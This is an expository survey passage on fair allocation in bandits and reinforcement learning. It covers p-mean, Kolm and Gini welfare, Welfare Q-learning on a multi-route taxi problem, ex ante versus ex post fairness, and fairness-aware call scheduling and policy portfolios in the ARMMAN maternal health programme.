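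When p is negative, a high upper limit makes the algorithm less likely to visit a patient, whereas in the drug trial it made the algorithm more likely to try a drug. This is because patients who seem to gain more get fewer visits at negative exponents. Suppose the upper limits are 1.5 for a patient the clinic knows well and 4 for one it has rarely visited. The rarely visited patient gets 73 percent of the visits at p = 0.5 but only 38 percent at p = −1. The algorithm still learns about this patient, since every patient has some chance of a visit at any finite exponent below 1.

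### How much welfare is lost while learning

Regret here is a total over all weeks, not an average. After T weeks, ignoring logarithms, it is at most of order

L × (n + √(nkT))

where L is a limit on how strongly welfare reacts to changes in people's expected benefits. For a fixed group, the average loss per week falls like 1/√T.

The square root arises much as it does in the drug trial. Errors about a patient's benefit cause little loss in weeks when that patient is unlikely to get a visit, so their total loss is of order √N after the patient has had N visits. The sum over all n patients is largest when each has had kT/n visits, which gives n × √(kT/n), or √(nkT).

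For p-means, Pardeshi and colleagues set L to the highest possible benefit of a visit divided by the lowest. If benefits range from 1 to 4, L is 4, and if they can be as low as 0.01, L is 400. The guarantee therefore becomes useless when visits might do almost nothing for some patients. This value of L is meant to cover every exponent, but it is far too high for some. With equal weights, L = 1 is enough for both the average and the egalitarian limit.

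The proof also does not establish the stated value of L, because it applies the ratio to the numbers that enter the p-mean. These are expected benefits, so they depend on the visit probabilities as well. At p = 0.5, the patients with benefits of 4 and 1 have expected benefits of 3.2 and 0.2, a ratio of 16. Welfare reacts by a factor of only about 1.6 in this example, so the algorithm may work well anyway.

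Pardeshi and colleagues describe the bound as nearly the best possible, because no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √(nkT) when the aim is to maximize total benefit. The p-mean at p = 1 is the average, which is the total divided by n, so its known lower limit is n times smaller. The bound could therefore be far from the best possible in a large group. At p = 0 the clinic has nothing to learn, since the best probabilities do not depend on the benefits.

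The experiments used 50 simulated people with benefits between 0.1 and 1. Over periods from 1,000 to 256,000 rounds, regret grew no faster than the square root of the number of rounds. In runs of 10,000 rounds, regret fell as the exponent p rose from minus infinity to 0, was close to zero at p = 0, and then increased up to p = 1.

Regret was highest for an intermediate number of visits. With few visits there is little to misallocate, and with 50 everyone gets one every week, so the clinic cannot make a mistake. In the egalitarian limit, regret rose until there were about 20 visits per week and then dropped sharply. By then the person with the lowest benefit was getting a visit every week, so the lowest utility could not be raised any further and mistakes about the other people no longer mattered.

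In these experiments, each person counted 10 percent less than the one before, so the first counted about 175 times as much as the last. The pattern changed when the weights decreased in a different way. Each experiment had only five runs, all with the same 50 people, so the exact turning points may not apply to other groups.

### Kolm and Gini welfare

SWF-UCB also works with two rivals to the p-mean. Kolm welfare has a parameter c above zero:

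K = −(1/c) × log(average of e^(−c × utility))

Kolm welfare approaches the average utility as c approaches 0 and the lowest utility as c grows. If everyone gains the same amount, the score rises by that amount, so the ranking of options stays the same. A small gain in someone's utility counts in proportion to e^(−c × utility), which is smaller for people who are better off, so Kolm welfare satisfies the Pigou-Dalton principle.

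Gini welfare is a weighted sum of people's utilities, ranked from worst off to best off, with weights that never increase from one rank to the next. Siddique, Li and Cao note in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that Gini welfare satisfies the strict form of the Pigou-Dalton principle when the weights are positive and strictly decreasing. If some weights are equal, it may satisfy only the weak form.

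Suppose the clinic compares two plans for the patients with benefits of 4 and 1. One gives every visit to the first patient, and the other uses the best probabilities for p = −1. The last two columns show the results when each patient also gets 10 units of benefit from another service. Kolm welfare uses c = 1, and Gini welfare gives the worse-off patient a weight of 2/3 and the other a weight of 1/3.

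| Welfare | 4 and 0 | 1.33 and 0.67 | 14 and 10 | 11.33 and 10.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-mean, p = −1 | 0 | 0.89 | 11.67 | 10.99 |
| Kolm | 0.67 | 0.95 | 10.67 | 10.95 |
| Gini | 1.33 | 0.89 | 11.33 | 10.89 |

Without the extra service, sharing the visits gives higher p-mean and Kolm welfare, while giving them all to the first patient gives higher Gini welfare. With the extra service, giving them all to the first patient also gives higher p-mean welfare, because 14 and 10 are much closer in relative terms than 4 and 0. The Kolm and Gini rankings do not change, so a clinic that cannot say what level of health counts as zero has a reason to prefer either of them to the p-mean.

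Kolm welfare, by contrast, depends on the unit of measurement. If the clinic used a unit ten times as large, the first plan would give 0.4 and 0, and the second 0.13 and 0.07. With c still equal to 1, the first plan would now have the higher Kolm welfare. The clinic would have to multiply c by ten to keep the original ranking, but would not have to change p.

Gini welfare needs neither a fixed zero nor a fixed unit, but it violates the independence of unconcerned people, because someone's weight depends on how many others are worse off. Its best plan can also change abruptly. With these two patients, the first gets every visit as long as the weight on the worse-off patient is below 80 percent of the total. Above 80 percent, the best plan jumps to the egalitarian solution, 0.2 and 0.8. The best plan under Kolm welfare changes gradually, but it also gives the second patient no visits when c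 is below about 0.35. A p-mean with p below 1 always gives everyone some chance of a visit.

Kolm and Gini welfare are both easier to learn with than p-mean welfare, judging by the proofs. The factor L in the regret bound is 1 for Kolm welfare and the sum of the weights for Gini welfare, however little some patients gain from a visit.

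## A taxi serving several routes: fairness before or after chance

A clinic can visit any patient next week, whoever it visited this week, but a taxi has fewer options because its next trip has to start where the last one ended. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, built a test problem around a taxi. It moves on a grid with several routes, each with a starting point, a destination and an unlimited supply of passengers, and it can carry only one passenger at a time. Each delivery earns 30 points for that passenger's route. Each route counts as one person, whose utility is the route's running total of points, and welfare is the p-mean of those totals.

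The problem is a Markov decision process. At each step, the taxi's state is its position and the destination of any passenger on board. The taxi takes an action, such as driving one square north or picking someone up. The state and action determine the probability of each next state and the points each route receives. "Markov" means that nothing earlier affects these.

### Why the best move depends on the past

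With only one total to maximize, a planner can work backwards. The planner finds the best result obtainable from each state with one step left, then with two steps left, and so on, using the rule

value of a state = highest, over all actions, of (points now + expected value of the next state)

Points already earned do not appear in this rule because they add the same amount to every option. The same is true for any weighted sum of the routes' totals, including the average (p = 1).

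The rule fails for p below 1. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) compare two futures, one that adds (1, 1) to the totals of two routes and one that adds (10, 0). If both routes start from nothing, the first future is better at p = 0 because the second scores 0. But if the routes already have (0, 10), the final totals are (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second future is better, scoring 10 against 3.3.

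Giving the neglected route a higher weight does not solve the problem. In another example from the same paper, a taxi starts in neighbourhood A with three steps left, and driving to B takes one of them. It can finish with (3, 0) by staying in A, (0, 2) by going straight to B, or (1, 1) by serving each once. The balanced outcome has the highest p-mean for every p below about 0.63, but no choice of weights gives it the highest weighted sum. If the weights add up to 1, (1, 1) scores as well as (3, 0) only when A's weight is at most a third, and as well as (0, 2) only when A's weight is at least a half. The balanced plan also requires two different actions in the same place, since the taxi first takes a passenger in A and then drives away empty.

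Memory matters more when chance affects the rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) describes an example in which chance first gives 4 points to one of two routes, and the taxi then chooses which route gets another 4. A taxi that tracks the totals always reaches (4, 4). One that knows only its current state picks the wrong route half the time and ends with (8, 0) or (0, 8), so for any p of 0 or less its average score is 2 instead of 4. In Fan and colleagues' version with n routes, the average score without memory is 1/n of the score with it.

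Peng and colleagues repair the backward method by adding the totals and the time left to the state. With no steps left, the value is the p-mean of the totals. Before that, it is

V(state, totals, steps left) = highest, over all actions, of the expected V(next state, totals + new points, steps left − 1)

The planner now needs a value for every combination of totals. Peng and colleagues round the totals down to a grid to keep the number of combinations manageable. For a fixed number of routes and a sufficiently smooth welfare function, their method comes provably close to the best expected welfare without examining every history. It still becomes impractical with many routes. If each total can take 100 values, two routes have 10,000 combinations and ten have 10²⁰.

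Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Fan and colleagues point out that dividing indivisible goods is a special case of the problem, in which each item is a state and each action gives the item to someone. Unless P = NP, no fast method can come arbitrarily close to the best geometric mean in every such case, even though these problems involve no chance.

### Welfare Q-learning

Fan and colleagues' 2022 algorithm predates this repair and takes a shortcut. It adapts Q-learning, a standard method for learning by trial when the effects of the taxi's actions are not known in advance. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate of the points still to come for each state and action. After each step, it moves the estimate for the action just taken part of the way towards the points just earned plus the discounted best estimate for the new state.

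In Welfare Q-learning, each table entry is a list with one number per route. The taxi adds each action's list to the totals so far and takes the action with the highest p-mean, apart from occasional random moves to explore. A route that has received little therefore gets priority. But when the algorithm updates the table, it chooses the best list for the new state by the p-mean of the future points, without adding the totals so far.

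This shortcut can hide good options. Suppose the totals so far are (0, 10) and the taxi is one step away from a choice between (1, 1) and (10, 0). The table records only (1, 1) for going there, because (1, 1) has the higher geometric mean on its own. If another route brings (2, 2), the taxi compares (1, 11) with (2, 12) and takes that route, although it could have reached (10, 10) by going on to the choice. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their table is not guaranteed to be optimal and describe its entries as a lower bound on what is achievable.

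They also present a proof that the table converges to a unique set of values, but the proof has a gap. It requires similar tables to lead to similar updates. For some state, one table might have the lists (4, 1) and (1, 4.01), and another (4.01, 1) and (1, 4). Corresponding numbers differ by at most 0.01, but at p = 0 the algorithm selects (1, 4.01) from the first table and (4.01, 1) from the second, and these differ by about 3 in each entry. The algorithm may still converge in practice, as it appeared to do in the experiments.

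Those experiments aimed for the highest geometric mean, with results averaged over 50 runs.

| Method | Result on the taxi problem |
|---|---|
| Welfare Q-learning | Highest geometric mean, second-highest average |
| The same table, ignoring totals when choosing | Lower on both |
| One policy per route, switching every 227 steps | Geometric mean slightly below Welfare Q-learning |
| Best fixed weights on the routes | Highest average, lowest geometric mean |

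With fixed weights, the taxi kept to the easiest routes and neglected the others. Switching between single-route policies worked well because a good plan for the taxi is to serve one route for a while and then move to another. Switching did worse in a second test, where an agent gathered gold, gems and swords that appeared at random, because an agent looking only for gold walks past nearby gems. Welfare Q-learning had the highest geometric mean in that test too, but on the taxi problem it learned more slowly as the number of routes grew.

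The rival methods in 2022 were simple, and none had a guarantee for expected welfare. In 2025, Peng and colleagues, including three of the four original researchers, introduced a method that did. Vamplew and Foale pointed out a further problem in 2026. A policy that depends on running totals still needs measurements of everyone's benefits after training ends. A taxi firm that records its trips can provide these easily, but a robot may have relied on laboratory sensors that it does not have in the field.

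Estimating the missing benefits does not fully replace observing them. In the example with 4 points for a random route, the average benefit is (2, 2), which does not show which route was lucky. A policy trained on the true totals then scores 2 instead of 4. If there is a safe alternative worth (3, 3), a planner who knows beforehand that the totals will be hidden should take it and score 3.

### Two ways to score a gamble

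Suppose a taxi serving two routes finishes a shift with totals of (4, 1) or (1, 4), each with probability one half. At p = 0 both outcomes have welfare 2, so the expected welfare, which is the ex post measure, is 2. The ex ante measure is the welfare of people's prospects. Each route's expected total is 2.5, so ex ante welfare is 2.5. A policy that guarantees (2.2, 2.2) has welfare 2.2 on both measures, which makes it better than the coin toss ex post but worse ex ante.

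| p | Expected welfare of the toss | Welfare of its expected totals | Welfare of a certain (2.2, 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| −1 | 1.60 | 2.50 | 2.20 |
| −∞ | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.20 |

Measured by expected welfare, the certain outcome is better than the toss for every p below about 0.4. It is never better when measured by the welfare of expected totals, because the toss gives both routes the same expected total and p then makes no difference, as with the shuffled queue in the drug trial. For p up to 1, the p-mean is concave, so by Jensen's inequality expected welfare is never higher than the welfare of expected totals. *AETDICE* (2026) describes the two measures as the central paradigms of learning with non-linear welfare.

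The choice of measure also changes how hard the problem is. Expected totals depend only on how often, on average, the taxi takes each action in each state at each time. A policy that randomizes in the right proportions can reproduce those frequencies without tracking anyone's total. The forgetful taxi in Vamplew and Foale's example can toss a coin to decide who gets the second 4 points. This gives expected totals of (4, 4) and a score of 4 by the second measure, so the taxi loses nothing by forgetting. Fan and colleagues note that one can compute the best policy for this measure efficiently, whereas the measure they chose is hard to optimize.

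Anyone who adopts expected welfare has to choose a scale for welfare as well as a value of p, because the scale affects how gambles are ranked. In their experiments, Fan and colleagues maximized the sum of the logarithms of the totals (with a small constant added to avoid the logarithm of zero) and treated this as equivalent to maximizing the geometric mean. Apart from the constant, the two measures rank guaranteed outcomes identically, but they can rank gambles differently. For example, an even chance of (9, 9) or (1, 1) has an expected geometric mean of 5, compared with 4 for a guaranteed (4, 4), so the gamble ranks higher. On the logarithmic scale the gamble ranks lower, with an expected value of 1.10 per route compared with 1.39 for the guaranteed outcome.

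### Harsanyi, Diamond and the ex post view

Economists had argued about the same choice long before anyone trained a taxi. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi started from three premises:

1. Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
2. A planner acting for society also ranks gambles by the expected value of some score for each outcome.
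3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner.

He proved that the planner's score must then be a weighted sum of people's utilities. If the planner treats everyone alike, the weights are equal and p = 1.

A fair coin toss between (4, 1) and (1, 4) gives each person an expected utility of 2.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a certain (2.5, 2.5). By the third premise, the planner is indifferent too. By the second, the toss is worth the average of what (4, 1) and (1, 4) are worth, and these are equally good if the planner treats the two people alike. So (4, 1) must be exactly as good as (2.5, 2.5). The same reasoning applies to any two utilities and their average, so the planner cannot prefer an equal split to an unequal one with the same total. At p = 0, (4, 1) scores 2 and (2.5, 2.5) scores 2.5, so anyone who uses that exponent has to give up a premise.

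Peter Diamond rejected the second premise in a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper. Suppose a planner can give everything to one person, or toss a fair coin to decide which of two people gets it. Under that premise, a planner who treats the two alike must be indifferent, because each result of the toss is as good as the certain outcome. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives the other person a chance. In his view, an individual may reasonably care only about final results, but a society also has reason to care about how it chooses.

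The welfare of expected totals captures this judgement. At p = 0, a certain (4, 1) scores 2 and the toss scores 2.5. But if the coin toss results in (4, 1), the planner again faces an outcome that scores 2 and could raise the score to 2.5 by tossing again, and so on without end. A supporter of fair lotteries can sensibly reply that the loser has already had a fair chance, but this commits the planner to scoring the original gamble and then sticking to the result, even when another option would score higher on a fresh calculation.

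A defender of Harsanyi can try to explain Diamond's judgement by people's utilities. If losing a fair toss is easier to bear than being passed over, then the two outcomes are not equally good for the loser, and Diamond's example does not contradict the second premise. But this reply does not help if one thinks the toss is fairer even when the loser feels no better about it.

Supporters of the ex post view give up the third premise instead. They hold that people experience outcomes, not expectations, so a planner should score each possible outcome by its p-mean and average the scores. At p = 0, a coin toss between (4, 1) and (1, 4) scores 2, while a toss between (4, 4) and (1, 1) scores 2.5. Each person faces the same risk in both tosses, but only the first leaves one person far behind the other.

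The drawback is that the planner may overrule everybody. Both people expect more from the first toss than from a certain 2.2, but the planner still chooses 2.2. The best defence is that they agree only because neither knows who will end up with 1. That person would object to the toss if they knew. But nobody does know, and people accept such risks all the time. An ex post planner also sees no value in Diamond's coin, because (4, 1) for certain scores the same as the toss.

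| What the planner uses | Ranks gambles by an expected score | Respects unanimous preferences among gambles | Favours a more equal split of the same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility (p = 1) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Expected welfare (finite p below 1) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Welfare of expected totals (finite p below 1) | No | Yes | Yes |

Before choosing a row, the planner should check what the numbers measure. Harsanyi's theorem is about utilities that reflect how people rank gambles, and points for completed trips may not do that. Suppose each route's passengers consider a coin toss between 4 and 1 points as good as a certain 2, and the logarithm of the points describes their attitude to risk in general. Under Harsanyi's theorem, the planner should then add up logarithms, which ranks certain outcomes the same way as p = 0. Everybody also prefers a certain 2.2 to the toss, so choosing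 it overrules nobody. The dispute arises only if the totals already account for people's own attitudes to risk.

### Does only one measure ensure fairness?

Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* that maximizing expected welfare "cannot theoretically ensure fairness" and that one must maximize the welfare of expected returns instead. Their reason is that the welfare function is non-linear. This explains why the two measures differ, but it is not a reason to favour either.

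The claim fails for a policy that runs once. A coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives expected totals of (0.5, 0.5), so the welfare of expected totals, the measure Siddique and colleagues recommend, is higher for the toss than for a certain (0.49, 0.49) at every p. But one route gets nothing whichever way the coin lands. Fan and colleagues used a similar example to explain why they chose expected welfare. Expected welfare favors equal results, while the welfare of expected totals favors equal chances. Neither measure can ensure both, and below p = 1 neither guarantees even the kind of equality it favors, because a large enough gain in efficiency can outweigh it.

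The method in the 2026 paper does not match the paper's own claim. It trains a scoring network by rewarding each action with the change it makes to the welfare of the running totals. Over a run, these changes sum to the final welfare minus the starting welfare, so the expected total reward is expected final welfare, apart from a constant. Siddique and colleagues say that maximizing this reward is equivalent to maximizing the welfare of expected returns, but the two can differ when chance plays a part. They use Gini welfare, and with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, the toss between (4, 1) and (1, 4) again has an expected welfare of 2, while the welfare of its expected returns is 2.5.

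In one test, Siddique and colleagues had an agent manage the populations of two endangered species, sea otters and their prey, the northern abalone. They averaged each species' results over 100 simulated runs before applying the welfare function. A policy that wiped out the otters in half of the runs and the abalone in the other half could score well this way, but a real ecosystem has only one run and would lose one of the two species.

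The usual advice is to use expected welfare when a single run matters and the welfare of expected totals when a policy runs many times. Vamplew and Foale give this advice, as does *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025), which looks for small sets of policies that do well at every exponent under either measure. But repetition reduces inequality only if the same people take part each time. If the taxi tosses its coin every day for the same two routes, their average daily totals even out. The expected geometric mean of those averages is 2 after one day, 2.25 after two days and 2.45 after ten, so the toss is better than the certain 2.2 by the second day, and the two measures nearly agree by the tenth. If the passengers are different each day, their totals are as unequal after a hundred runs as after one.

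### When to take stock

So far, only the totals at the end of a run have counted. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which timing also matters. Two countries share 80,000 doses of a vaccine over four months. Under one plan, country A gets 20,000 in each of the first two months and B gets 20,000 in each of the last two. Under the other, both get 10,000 every month. Both plans give each country 40,000 doses, but under the first, people in B wait two months for any protection.

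A planner can account for the wait by scoring the totals every month. At p = 0, the monthly scores under the first plan are 0, 0, 28,000 and 40,000, an average of about 17,000. Under the second plan they are 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000, an average of 25,000. At p = 1 both plans average 25,000, because the same number of doses arrives each month. Alamdari and colleagues give general definitions for scoring at every step, at regular intervals or after chosen events, such as every millionth dose. The choice of interval matters too, because a taxi scored on each step separately would always get 0 at p = 0, like the clinic's two patients who alternate visits.

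Counting everything since the beginning can also seem unfair. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, imagine that Alice is the only participant for ten rounds and Bob then joins. If each round brings one item worth 1 to whoever gets it, a planner who evens out the full totals gives Bob the next ten items in a row, although Alice never took anything from him. Kumar and Yeoh suggest letting old benefits fade:

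remembered total = δ × previous remembered total + new benefit

At δ = 0 only the present round counts, and at δ = 1 all past rounds count in full. With δ = 0.9, Alice's ten items count as about 6.5 when Bob arrives, and that weight keeps shrinking while he catches up. He gets five items in a row before Alice gets another. A benefit loses half its weight after about 7 rounds at δ = 0.9, 69 at δ = 0.99 and 693 at δ = 0.999.

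Kumar and Yeoh support this with psychological research showing that people give less weight to distant events when they judge fairness. The rule is therefore likely to match popular judgements, but the research does not show that old claims lapse. If Bob had been present all along and the planner had passed him over, forgetting would reward the neglect. Kumar and Yeoh accept that a full memory suits areas such as education funding, where the aim may be to correct historical disparities. Forgetting also makes more sense for meals than for schooling, which stays useful for years.

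They also argue that fading totals are easier to learn with. If nobody can gain more than 1 per step, a full total can reach 10,000 after 10,000 steps, while a fading total at δ = 0.99 never exceeds 100. With fading totals, the range of numbers a learning algorithm has to handle therefore stays the same however long the task lasts.

In Kumar and Yeoh's experiments, an agent repeatedly gave two items to two of ten people. Eight people valued an item at a random amount between 0 and 1, and the other two at a random amount between 0.8 and 1, so an agent rewarded only for the total value would keep favouring those two. The reward was mostly the change in Nash or egalitarian welfare. They trained each agent for a million steps, in episodes of between 100 and 10,000 steps, and repeated each experiment ten times.

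Agents with no memory produced high inequality throughout. Agents with a full memory did well in episodes of up to 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps they were no better than agents with no memory. Agents with fading memories continued to learn fair policies in the longest episodes. For Nash welfare, δ = 0.9 was enough, but egalitarian welfare needed δ = 0.99, probably because its score changes only when the worst-off person's total does, which gives the agent less to learn from.

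The experiments show that this kind of agent learns badly from totals that keep growing, but not that it has to forget. Dividing everyone's total by the number of steps so far keeps the numbers small and leaves the p-mean ranking unchanged. Kumar and Yeoh object that an agent using such averages must also know how many steps have passed, a number without an upper limit. But their episodes had a fixed length, so the agent could have used the fraction of the episode completed, which never exceeds 1. They did not test an agent that remembered everything in this form, which is the relevant comparison for a planner who thinks old neglect still counts.

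## A maternal health programme: choosing the exponent

In the cases so far, the planner already had an exponent, but a real organisation has to choose one. ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit, sends pregnant women and new mothers automated one- or two-minute voice messages, timed to the stage of the pregnancy or the age of the baby. About 90 percent of the women live below the World Bank's international poverty line, and about 22 percent drop out within three months. Health workers therefore phone some of the women to answer questions and encourage them to keep listening. *Finite-Horizon Single-Pull Restless Bandits* (2025) puts the programme at about 200,000 mothers at a time, with enough staff for 1,000 calls a week, so calling everyone once would take nearly four years.

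*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that began choosing whom to call in April 2022 and has served more than 350,000 mothers. A mother counts as engaged in a week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. Her engagement can change whether or not anyone calls her, so choosing whom to call is a restless bandit problem. SAHELI uses her age, income, education and other registration details to estimate how likely she is to start or stop listening, with and without a call. It then calculates her Whittle index, the smallest bonus for not calling her that would make a planner indifferent between calling and not calling. The mothers with the highest indices get the calls.

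SAHELI gives one point for each week a mother is engaged, whoever she is, so its objective is total engagement, which corresponds to p = 1. In a seven-week trial with 23,003 mothers, choosing whom to call this way reduced the loss of engagement by 32 percent compared with making no calls. Calling mothers in rotation reduced it by only 5 percent, which could easily have been chance.

Engagement is only a stand-in for benefit. In a later trial, health workers interviewed 1,554 mothers three months after their due dates. Mothers selected by SAHELI and called by health workers scored 0.31 on whether they were still taking calcium pills, compared with 0.24 for similar mothers who had received no call. For iron pills, the scores were 0.28 and 0.23. Verma and colleagues call both differences significant, but the p-value for iron is 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

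### Rewards that favour particular groups

Health workers may want something other than the highest total. In *Balancing Act*, Verma, Boehmer and colleagues (2024) let a worker type a request such as "Prioritize low-income beneficiaries and older beneficiaries". A language model then writes 20 candidate reward functions as code. One candidate might give two points for an engaged week if the mother is both older and poor, one point if she is only one of these, and none otherwise. Doubling a mother's points doubles her Whittle index, so she moves up the list.

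Calls to older mothers leave fewer calls for low-income mothers, so the two parts of the request compete. The system simulates each candidate, scores how well it serves each part, and combines the scores with a p-mean. The user sets the exponent by choosing utilitarian, Nash or egalitarian welfare. If each score is between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times its true value, the candidate the system chooses has a true p-mean at most 19 percent below the best candidate's, whatever the exponent.

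The p-mean covers only the groups in the request. In one simulation, a language model without this selection step was asked to favour low-income mothers and produced a reward function that lowered engagement among highly educated mothers. An egalitarian exponent would not have protected the highly educated mothers, because the request did not include them. Users can also ask for the other groups' engagement to stay the same.

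The problem of negative utilities also arises here, because the simulator scores each group by its percentage change from the ordinary calling policy, which can be a loss. Losses of 20 and 10 percent have a product of 0.02, while two gains of 10 percent have a product of 0.01. A user who chose Nash welfare could therefore get a policy that harms both groups, unless the software first excludes or shifts the negative scores.

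### Building a portfolio

Kim and colleagues let the user choose from a small set of policies, called a portfolio, instead of choosing p at the start. They look for a portfolio such that, for every p up to 1, at least one policy in it achieves a fraction α of the best possible p-mean. (This α is unrelated to alpha-fairness.)

Suppose ARMMAN has three calling policies and two equally large groups of mothers. The table gives each group's average number of engaged weeks out of 12, followed by the p-means.

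| Policy | Younger mothers | Older mothers | p = 1 | p = 0 | p = −1 | p = −∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 4 | 6.50 | 6.00 | 5.54 | 4.00 |
| B | 7 | 5.5 | 6.25 | 6.20 | 6.16 | 5.50 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The search for a portfolio cannot start at p = −∞ and move up in finite steps, so it starts at

p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α)

where N is the number of utilities in the p-mean. The factor N^(1/|p|), which limits how far a p-mean can exceed the lowest utility, is exactly 1/α at p₀. The best policy for p₀ is therefore within the factor α of the best for every lower exponent too. With α = 0.9, the starting exponent is about −6.6 for two groups and −23.6 for twelve.

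A line search then finds how far up the range this policy remains good enough. It uses two exponents, a and b, with a starting at the policy's own exponent and b starting at 1.

1. If the policy's score at a is at least α times the best possible score at b, the search stops.
2. Otherwise, it finds the best possible score at the midpoint between a and b.
3. If the policy's score at a is at least √α times that midpoint score, a moves up to the midpoint. If not, b moves down to it.
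4. The search returns to step 1.

When the search stops, the policy is good enough for every exponent from a to b, because p-means never fall as p rises. Between a and b, the policy scores at least what it scores at a, and no policy scores more than the best score at b. If b is still 1, the portfolio is complete. Otherwise, the best policy for b joins the portfolio and a new line search starts from b.

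In the example with α = 0.9, policy C is the best at p = −6.6 and scores 6. This is more than 0.9 × 6.5 = 5.85, so C alone is a complete portfolio. With α = 0.95, the method returns C and B.

The portfolio stays small because the best possible score can grow only so much. Suppose every reward lies between L and U, both above zero, and let κ (kappa) be the ratio U/L. The search lowers b only when the best possible score there is more than 1/√α times the policy's score. Each new exponent therefore raises the best possible score by at least that factor, while the total rise from p₀ to 1 cannot exceed κ. The number of policies is at most

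1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/α)

which is of order ln κ / ln(1/α). With κ = 10, this allows up to 44 policies for α = 0.9 and 7 for α = 0.5. With κ = 100 and α = 0.9 it allows 88. The number of people doesn't appear in the bound, because adding people only lowers the starting exponent.

If a reward can be zero, as when a taxi earns no points while driving, κ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. But the argument uses only the ratio of the best average to the best score at p₀, which can be far smaller than κ. In the example it is 6.5/6, or about 1.08.

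### What the portfolios achieved

For the health experiment, Kim and colleagues simulated 12 weeks of calls to 2,100 mothers, using data ARMMAN collected in January 2022. They took 200 reward functions from the language-model system and one trained policy for each. The p-mean combined the totals from several reward functions, each favouring different groups of mothers, so a low exponent gave more weight to the lowest-scoring reward function, not to the least engaged mother. In this experiment and a disaster-relief problem, they applied the p-mean to expected totals, but for the taxi problem they applied it to the totals from each run and then took the expectation.

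The table shows the fraction of the best p-mean that each portfolio reached at its worst exponent. Kim and colleagues checked 1,000 exponents for the health and disaster problems and 50 for the taxi problem.

| Policies in the portfolio | Health calls | Disaster relief | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.924 | 0.706 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.904 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.994 | 1.000 | – |
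| 7 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 8 | – | – | 0.87 |
| 10 | – | – | 0.99 |

The health result of 0.924 is for a portfolio of one, which contains the best policy for the low starting exponent. This policy still had at least 92.4 percent of the highest average. Going from utilitarian welfare to a strongly egalitarian standard therefore reduced the average by at most 7.6 percent, far less than in the worst cases for the price of fairness.

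This holds only among the 200 policies. Each was trained for a single reward function rather than a p-mean of several, so a better policy may exist for some exponents, and the true fractions would then be lower. The study was also a secondary analysis of old data, and nobody used a portfolio to decide which mothers to call. The effect of a call is hard to estimate from such records because so few mothers receive one. Verma and colleagues had to generate these effects artificially in their 2024 paper.

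In the invented disaster-relief problem, an agency divides aid among 12 clusters of neighbourhoods that differ in income, population density and distance from critical infrastructure. If a cluster gets less than it needs, its need may grow. The 10,000 candidate policies were built from rules such as serving the poorest or the most populous clusters first. The exponent mattered more here, since a single policy reached only 0.706. But each cluster counted as one person, although their populations ranged from 36 to 2,782, so a policy that is egalitarian across clusters can be far from egalitarian across people.

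In the taxi problem, which had four routes, larger portfolios sometimes did worse. This can happen because the method builds a new portfolio for each target α instead of adding to the previous one. The portfolio of eight also missed its target of 0.9. Kim and colleagues attributed this to randomness in the learning algorithm and the difficulty of finding the best policy, which the guarantee assumes can be found. They used Welfare Q-learning, which can overlook good options. *Provably Small Portfolios for Multiobjective Optimization with Application to Subsidized Facility Location* (2025) allows for an imperfect solver in the related problem of keeping several costs low. If the solver's cost is within a factor of β of the lowest, the portfolio's is within a factor of β(1 + ε), where ε is a tolerance the user sets.

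### Baselines and computing cost

Kim and colleagues compared their method with two kinds of random portfolio, averaged over ten draws. One contained the best policies for randomly chosen exponents, and the other randomly chosen policies. They also tested a version of their own method that needs less computation. It starts with a low exponent and p = 1, then repeatedly adds the midpoint of whichever interval seems worst covered. The numbers in brackets are how many times each version computed the best policy for an exponent.

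| Method | Health calls, 7 policies | Disaster relief, 5 policies | Taxi, 10 policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.000 (69) | 1.000 (62) | 0.99 (144) |
| Cheaper version | 0.990 (7) | 0.921 (5) | 0.92 (10) |
| Random exponents | 0.953 | 0.889 | 0.65 |
| Random policies | 0.667 | 0.627 | 0.60 |

Random exponents did well in the health data, where two of them already reached 0.941. Most of the benefit came from finding the best policy for whatever exponents were used, rather than from choosing the exponents carefully. Choosing them carefully mattered much more for the taxi.

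Computation is a serious obstacle only if each exponent requires training a new policy. With 200 existing policies, one can simulate each once, record the expected totals and calculate every p-mean from those. When training is necessary, Kim and colleagues suggest starting from the best policy for a nearby exponent. They prove that this policy's loss at the new exponent, as a share of the highest possible total, is at most κ ln κ times the difference between the exponents. With κ = 10, this bound is informative only for exponents less than about 0.04 apart, so the shortcut has to be justified by how well it works in practice.

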